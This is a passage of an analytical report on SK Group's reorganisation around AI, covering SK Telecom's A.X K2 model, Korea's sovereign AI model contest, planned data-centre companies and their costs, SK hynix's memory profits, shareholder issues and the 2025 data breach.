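In June 2026 SK tried a looser arrangement, an AI fund with NTT of Japan and Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan. The partners only have to agree on what to invest in, which is easier than agreeing on how to build a model. But a fund gives them stakes in other companies' technology rather than technology of their own.

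### What SK Telecom has built itself

SK Telecom released its largest model, A.X K2, in July 2026. It has 688 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from 519 billion in its predecessor, A.X K1, according to Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use*. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run it on their own machines.

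A bigger model normally costs more to run. SK Telecom limited the increase by having A.X K2 use only about 33 billion of its parameters, or 5 percent, at a time. It also changed the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others. Kim Tae-yoon, who leads the company's model development, told 안 (2026), in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"*, that A.X K2 processes 67.7 percent more text in a given time than A.X K1 when the input is 120,000 tokens long. Long inputs matter because an AI agent has to keep track of documents, earlier steps and tool results.

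The training data changed as well. SK Telecom collected about 16.2 trillion tokens of text, graded the documents by educational value and difficulty, and trained on about 8.5 trillion, 15 percent less than it had used for A.X K1 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'*). The average score on 14 benchmarks still rose by 32.2 percentage points.

SK Telecom credits much of the gain to better data. That may be right, but the new model is also larger and has a different design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data helped. Such a large gain may also mean that the company's previous model was weak.

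### Winning the government's contest

The government bears part of the cost through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which began in 2025 and supports Korean models meant to rival American and Chinese ones. The science ministry lends the teams Nvidia processors and drops the weakest at each stage. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and the startup Motif Technologies later joined. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that the ministry eliminated Motif in August.

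SK Telecom came first of the four, according to the full scores that the ministry published on 27 August after Motif asked for them:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif, the team with the best benchmark results, came last. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. SK Telecom earned 8.8 points from the part of the contest based on that index, against Motif's 11.9. It made up points on a Korean benchmark that tests language and reliability, and with professional AI users. The ministry also praised its large commercial deployments, which result as much from SK Telecom's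 customer base as from the model.

A.X K2 is therefore a good model for Korean users, but probably not the strongest Korea has produced. Its lead over Upstage was 0.7 points out of 100, so SK Telecom could easily lose the next round. The ministry will choose two of the three remaining teams after an evaluation, which ZDNet Korea reports will take place in February 2027.

Chinese open-weight models are a harder test for A.X, because Korean companies can download those too. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said matching the richest American companies was an unrealistic goal. He hoped instead to come close to the best Chinese models, according to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). Electronic Times reported that the goal was to surpass the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Either goal implies that the government thinks Korean models are still behind.

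Ryu also said that giving each team a thousand processors would not close the gap. The project had already spent about 200 billion won and drawn complaints that it was losing the race with foreign companies, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). The government now plans a separate programme called Frontier AI, with about 4.7 trillion won of public investment and a similar amount from private companies. It has not chosen the participants, and the last two teams in the current contest will not qualify automatically. SK Telecom clearly wants to take part. *SKT, 양대 CIC 체제 개편⋯'사업총괄' 신설해 통신·AI 역량 결집* (안, 2026) reported that the company's December reorganisation made one division responsible for A.X and Frontier AI.

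### Who uses A.X

SK Telecom's work for the defence ministry best shows why SK builds its own models. The company has supplied the ministry with three quantised versions of A.X K1, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory, and hopes to supply A.X K2 as well. Military users can run the model on their own closed systems, without sending secrets to an outside company.

Factories have a similar reason to keep data in-house. SK Telecom is testing an agent with the manufacturers KG Steel and Conec. The agent learns from past defects on the production line and suggests what caused a new one and what to do about it. Experienced workers often carry this knowledge in their heads, so a good system could preserve it after they retire. SK Telecom has not reported how many defects the trials have prevented.

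The largest group of users could come from AI for All, a government scheme to give everyone in Korea free access to AI. In August the ministry chose three consortiums to run it, led respectively by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. They will share 512 Nvidia processors in 2026 and later get help with the cost of a nationwide service, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026). SK Telecom's version relies mainly on A.X K2. *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지…SKT, 정부 AI 사업서 '존재감'* (안, 2026) reports that it is meant to make calls and bookings as well as answer questions, and that people will be able to reach it by telephone or text message. This is close to the agent for every citizen that Chey called for in July, with public money covering much of the cost. The companies planned to launch by the end of 2026.

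So far A.X has brought SK Telecom more government work than proven income. *독자 AI 키운 SKT, 내년엔 수익화…통신 결합해 외산 AI와 차별화* (조, 2026) reports that the company plans to start making money from its own AI in 2027 by combining it with telecoms services. SK Telecom can't charge much for the model alone because anyone can download it.

### Does it make sense to do both?

Offering both partners' models and its own lets SK Telecom serve customers with different needs. A call centre needs the best answers it can get at a reasonable price, and Claude or GPT may well provide them. A defence ministry also has to consider who controls the model and whether a foreign company or government could cut off access. Having its own model also gives SK Telecom a fallback if a partner raises prices.

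Privacy alone is a weaker reason to build a model than it seems, because a Korean factory could keep its data in-house by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. OpenAI is also discussing with several Korean companies how to process requests to its models inside the country. A domestic model adds independence and confidence in who trained it. Those matter a great deal to the military and some public bodies, but a steelmaker may care more about which model is best at finding faults.

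SK's partners don't seem to mind the competition yet. Kim Kyoung-hoon of OpenAI welcomed the government's spending on Korean models, saying that customers need a choice of models and prices and that the spending helps train people the whole industry can use. As a foreign company's representative in Korea, he was unlikely to say otherwise. Korean AI companies also compete and cooperate with one another. Upstage is competing with SK Telecom for a place in the final two, has joined KT's group for AI for All, and is working under SK Telecom's lead on a bid to build a cybersecurity model.

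The stronger objection is the cost. Kim Tae-yoon says the next A.X model will have around a trillion parameters, and Frontier AI would require private investors to put in trillions of won. That is more than SK Telecom's 2025 operating profit, and the company also wants to build data centres. It is easy to defend a modest domestic model for customers who can't use a foreign one, particularly while the state supplies processors. Trying to catch up with the best Chinese laboratories would cost far more, and SK Telecom would be spending the money to compete with companies whose models it can already buy or download.

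## How has SK Group been reorganised around AI, and what has it earned?

### From batteries to AI

Before it turned to AI, SK built its growth strategy on batteries, biotechnology and chips, or "BBC". The chips did well, unlike the batteries. Asia Business Daily's *SK Business Strategy 'Not BBC but ABC?'* reported that by June 2024 critics had repeatedly complained about the battery business's poor performance and overlapping investments within the group. The newspaper expected SK to slow down in batteries and put AI first, and changed the nickname to "ABC".

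Chey told the SUPEX Council that month that green businesses and biotechnology should pursue "qualitative growth" based on sound management, which in practice meant less money for expansion. The council had led the discussion of portfolio rebalancing until the heads of the main companies took it up at a two-day meeting in late June. Each company's board then had to handle its own part.

By November 2024 SK had cut its net borrowings (debt minus cash) by 9 trillion won in six months, according to Asiae. It also planned to merge or sell more than 10 percent of its roughly 219 companies by the end of the year. The debt figure is a better measure of progress than the number of companies, because a sale brings in cash but a merger such as that of SK Innovation and SK E&S mostly combines two companies' debts in one set of accounts.

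At the November 2026 seminar, SK's executives agreed to continue cutting back with "Portfolio Rebalancing 2.0". SK's statement describes this as tidying up inefficient businesses and balancing new investment against financial health, taking into account how much cash each business generates. The statement includes no figures, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the second round succeeds.

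In October 2026, SK Inc. promoted Kim Sun-hyuk to president in charge of portfolio management to speed up the restructuring. SK Innovation also named a new chief executive, Cheong Seung-il, who once ran the state power company and has led an energy task force at SK hynix. Nam (2026) reports in *SK Group reshuffles energy leadership* that his co-chief executive, Kang Dong-soo, is expected to get more cash out of the existing businesses and put it into new ones.

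### The new companies

SK has also set up three companies for its AI investments. Two build or run data centres for SK Telecom, and the third invests SK hynix's money in the United States.

| Company | Owner | Task | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hyper | SK Telecom | Prepare gigawatt-scale data centres | 750 billion won by 2030 | Founded July 2026 |
| SK Horizon | SK Telecom 51%, KKR 29%, IMM-led group 20% | Run and expand existing data centres | 3.08 trillion won from the outside investors | Due in early 2027 |
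| HYAICO | SK hynix | Invest in AI | Up to $10 billion | SK hynix is converting a US subsidiary |

SK Hyper looks for sites and customers and builds substations. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom forms AI factory unit, SK Hyper* calls it "in effect, a business development vehicle", and its budget fits that description. According to Edaily (2026), SK Telecom planned to pay in 330 billion won in July 2026 and the other 420 billion by the end of 2030, depending on progress. The full 750 billion won is about 1 percent of what SK Telecom expects a single 1 GW centre to cost, so SK Hyper can prepare projects, but somebody else has to pay for building them.

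SK Horizon will take over the data centres that already have customers. SK Telecom intends to split the new company from SK Broadband, its fixed-line and television subsidiary, in the first quarter of 2027, if shareholders and the government approve. SK Horizon will run eight existing data centres, complete others in Ulsan and Seoul, and expand SK's submarine cables. Its planned data-centre capacity is 318 MW. About 180 MW of new capacity was under construction in November, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT 3Q 영업익 5523억·1040% ↑⋯"통신·AI 두 축으로 회복과 성장" [종합]*.

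The outside investors are KKR, an American investment firm, and a consortium of two Korean firms, IMM Investment and Stonebridge Capital. If their 3.08 trillion won buys 49 percent, SK Horizon is worth about 6.3 trillion won. SK Telecom said the deal demonstrated the strength of its data-centre business. It does show that professional investors will pay a good price for a modest number of centres, mostly in and around Seoul. It provides much less evidence about the gigawatt-scale plans, because KKR and the consortium are not investing in SK Hyper.

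SK Telecom's finance chief, Park Jong-seok, gave a similar reason for the separation on 4 November, 안 reported. He said SK Horizon already has most of its commercial contracts and financing, while SK Hyper still has to find both. Keeping them apart makes it easier to raise money for SK Horizon, the safer business.

HYAICO grew out of a plan that SK hynix announced in January 2026. SK hynix is restructuring Solidigm, its American flash-memory company, into an AI investment company, and will set up a separate subsidiary to keep the Solidigm name. Chey will chair HYAICO's board, and other current and former SK executives will join him, according to The Korea Times' *SK Group chairman to chair board of SK hynix's US AI arm* (2026). The board will know the group's needs well, but directors with long careers at SK may find it hard to turn down an investment that mainly helps another SK company,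 even though the money belongs to SK hynix's shareholders.

SK hynix also listed on Nasdaq in July 2026, which made its shares easier for American investors to buy but did not change how the group works.

### One AI agent for every employee

Chey also wants to reorganise the work inside these companies. At the Icheon Forum in June 2026 he proposed "one agent per person" for all of SK's employees. He said people should move from "my AI" to "our AI", meaning tools that improve a whole organisation's results, and promised to build many agents himself to communicate with staff. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Chey Tae-won* (2026), he also said that AI transformation was essentially operational improvement, which means collecting data carefully, then finding and fixing problems as they occur. This is sensible, because an agent that works from poor records will mostly reproduce the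 errors in them more quickly.

There is little evidence so far of what the agents achieve. The most specific figure concerns SK Biopharmaceuticals, which is developing targeted cancer drugs with SK Telecom's help. SK Telecom said in July that AI had helped cut the early stage of research to five months, from the usual one to two years. That would save a lot of time if it held across many projects, but it covers only one stage of drug development and involves specialised research rather than an assistant for every employee. SK could learn more by comparing teams that get agents early with similar teams that get them later.

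### What the data centres would cost

SK Telecom wants to open 5 GW of data centres in stages from 2029 and reach 15 GW by 2035. SK Telecom (2026) estimates that a typical 1 GW centre costs about 70 trillion won, partly because of rising memory prices. The larger figures below are multiples of that estimate, and the dollar amounts use the exchange rate of late October 2026.

| Capacity | Cost in won | Cost in dollars | Compared with SK Telecom's 2025 revenue |
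|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 70 trillion | $53 billion | 4 times |
| 5 GW | 350 trillion | $264 billion | 20 times |
| 15 GW | 1,050 trillion | $791 billion | 61 times |

SK Telecom expects money from strategic partners, long-term customer contracts and project financing, as well as its own funds. In project financing, banks lend to a separate company that owns the data centre, which repays them from the centre's income. The banks usually have little or no claim on the parent company, so they want a customer who has committed to pay for many years. Park said on 4 November that long-term contracts were an important basis for outside funding.

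The plan depends on customers that SK Telecom was still looking for. Park said that SK Hyper was negotiating terms for Ulsan with three or four unnamed global companies and had a building permit for part of the capacity. He hoped to secure customers for the first phase by the middle of 2027 and to start opening centres in the second half of 2029. In July, however, SK Telecom had said that it would begin operating an "AI factory" in 2027. Unless SK Hyper moves much faster than Park expects, that factory will have to be small and use space already under construction.

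Park acknowledged that SK Telecom will have to pay a share even with outside money. A tenth of the cost of 5 GW would be 35 trillion won, or about 16 years of operating profit at the rate of the first nine months of 2026. Selling Anthropic shares would cover only a small part of that. SK Telecom could afford a much smaller share, or a first phase of one gigawatt in which the customer buys its own processors.

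The 15 GW target looks more like an ambition than a plan. In its July announcement, SK Telecom gave locations for only a little over 3 GW, in the southeast and southwest of the country. BTW Media has since reported that Chungcheong, in central Korea, is also a target region and that the later stages will depend on demand and other conditions.

SK Telecom starts its case for demand with a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that the United States will be short of about 15 GW of data centres by 2030. SK Telecom's full plan would be as large as that shortfall. Some American companies will no doubt build abroad, but they could choose Japan, Southeast Asia or the Gulf over Korea, and other Korean companies are building too. KT, SK Telecom's main rival, plans more than 1 GW by 2031.

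SK Telecom also argues that demand is structural, because companies and public bodies increasingly use AI in their daily work, according to Fierce Network's *SK Telecom’s AI data center bet gains traction with 92.5% revenue growth* (2026). That is probably true worldwide, but a bank can't use it to judge whether a particular building in Ulsan will be full in 2032.

In October Newsway reported that brokers were optimistic about SK Telecom's shares but named two risks, the upfront cost of its AI processor rental business and uncertain cash flow. Park's answer is to match investment to contracts, bring in partners and spend in stages. This protects SK Telecom well against building empty data centres, provided it is willing to miss its 2029 target if the customers don't come.

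### What SK earns from AI

SK Telecom's AI data centres earned 136.2 billion won in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure available. That was about 3 percent of the company's total. The company reported growth of 92.5 percent over a year earlier, but revenue was below the 149.8 billion won it had reported for the third quarter of 2025. Either revenue fluctuates from quarter to quarter or the company has changed what it counts as AI data centre revenue.

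SK Telecom (2026) reported that its data centres brought in 519.9 billion won in 2025, up 34.9 percent. The division that sells AI and cloud services to businesses brought in about 199 billion won. Together they made up about 4 percent of SK Telecom's revenue. The Korea Times' *SK Telecom focuses on monetization of AI services* (2024) reported that the company aimed to earn more than 35 percent of its revenue from AI by 2030. At 2025's total revenue, that would require about 6 trillion won a year, more than eight times what the two businesses brought in.

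LG Uplus, the smallest of Korea's three mobile operators, earned 131.7 billion won from AI data centres in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SKT·LG유플 영업익 급증, KT만 6.1% 감소...성적표 엇갈렸다* (지, 2026). SK Telecom does not have a large lead in this business, though the two companies may define it differently. SK Telecom's operating profit recovered to 552.3 billion won that quarter from 48.4 billion, mostly because of its phone and internet business and because it no longer bore the costs of the 2025 data breach.

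In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of about 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). That profit was about 150 times SK Telecom's, and SK hynix earned as much in little more than a day as SK Telecom had in all of 2025. Not all of SK hynix's memory goes into AI servers, but demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce and expensive everywhere.

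One quarter of SK hynix's profit would more than cover the cost of a 1 GW data centre. But SK hynix has promised to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks. It could invest in a data centre on commercial terms, but shareholders could reasonably ask why it needed to own one when it could sell memory to the owner instead.

### Dependence on memory prices

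Profits this high depend on memory prices, which rise and fall sharply. If SK hynix's prices halved while its costs and sales volumes stayed the same, its quarterly profit would fall 63 percent, from 83 trillion won to about 31 trillion. The company would still be very profitable, but the group would have much less to invest.

SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, because new factories take years to build and the technology is getting harder. It has also signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) reports that the contract prices can move with the market within an agreed range. SK hynix also had 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt. The contracts and cash protect it well for the next two years, but less after that. SK hynix also gains the most if customers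 believe its forecast of a shortage until 2030 and sign early.

The high memory prices that benefit SK hynix also raise the cost of SK Telecom's data centres. This conflicts with Chey's flywheel, in which growth in one SK business is supposed to help the others. If memory became cheap because factories had caught up with demand, SK hynix would earn less, but SK Telecom could build for less.

### Minority shareholders

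Mergers within a family-controlled group create a conflict of interest. The holding company often owns shares in both companies, so its gains on one may offset its losses on the other. The remaining shareholders usually own only one of the companies, and they lose if the exchange ratio undervalues it. The merger of SK Innovation and SK E&S was a difficult case because SK E&S was unlisted, so it had no market price and its value had to be estimated. SK argued that the merger would help sell power to data centres, but that was a strategic reason to merge and did not show whether the ratio was fair.

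SK Inc. is treating shareholders more generously at SK ecoplant, the group's construction company, which now concentrates on chips and AI infrastructure. In November 2026 it offered to buy out the other shareholders for 88,000 won a share in cash, 53 percent above the market price, according to Newsway. That gives them less to complain about than shareholders who must accept another company's shares, but those who sell give up any future growth. SK ecoplant's operating profit had risen almost sevenfold in a year, to 1.465 trillion won in the first half of 2026. Newsway attributes the increase to the reorganisation of the company's businesses, so some of that profit may have come from elsewhere in the group.

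The trade-off for SK Telecom's shareholders is that new investors will own 49 percent of SK Horizon, the most established part of the data-centre business, while SK Telecom keeps all of the riskier SK Hyper. In return, SK Telecom gets help paying for the expansion and keeps control. Park has promised to announce the dividend policy from 2027 onwards before the first-quarter dividend, and has said that the policy will take the cost of the data centres into account.

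### Did SK Telecom neglect security?

A data breach in April 2025 led SK Telecom to lose about 800,000 mobile customers and change its chief executive, according to TelecomTV's *SKT pins 2026 hopes on AI after annus horribilis* (2026). The press also reported a lower figure of 650,000, which may cover a shorter period. Yoo Young-sang, who now heads the group's AI committee, ran the company at the time of the breach.

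The damage was worst in the third quarter of 2025, when SK Telecom was compensating its customers. Operating profit fell 90.9 percent, the company paid no dividend for the quarter, and its share of mobile subscribers dropped below 40 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT's Operating Profit Plunges 91%... "No Dividend for Q3* (2025). For the full year, revenue fell 4.7 percent to 17.1 trillion won and net profit fell 73 percent to 375.1 billion won.

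The breach came while SK Telecom was remaking itself as an AI company, which raises the question of whether the change weakened its security. The company responded to the breach with 500 billion won in customer benefits and a plan to spend 700 billion won on security over five years. It is adopting a "zero trust" system, which checks every user and device, even inside its own network. The size of the plan suggests that the company found its earlier protection inadequate.

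That doesn't show that AI took money away from security. The new security plan costs about 140 billion won a year, less than 1 percent of revenue, so SK Telecom could have paid for both. If AI played a part, it probably took managers' attention more than money. The risk of distraction has grown since, because SK Telecom is now setting up two data-centre companies, training a larger AI model and preparing a free AI service for the public while it rebuilds its defences. In 2026 it came first in Korea's three main customer-satisfaction surveys, which suggests that its customers have largely forgiven it, though they can't tell whether the network is secure.
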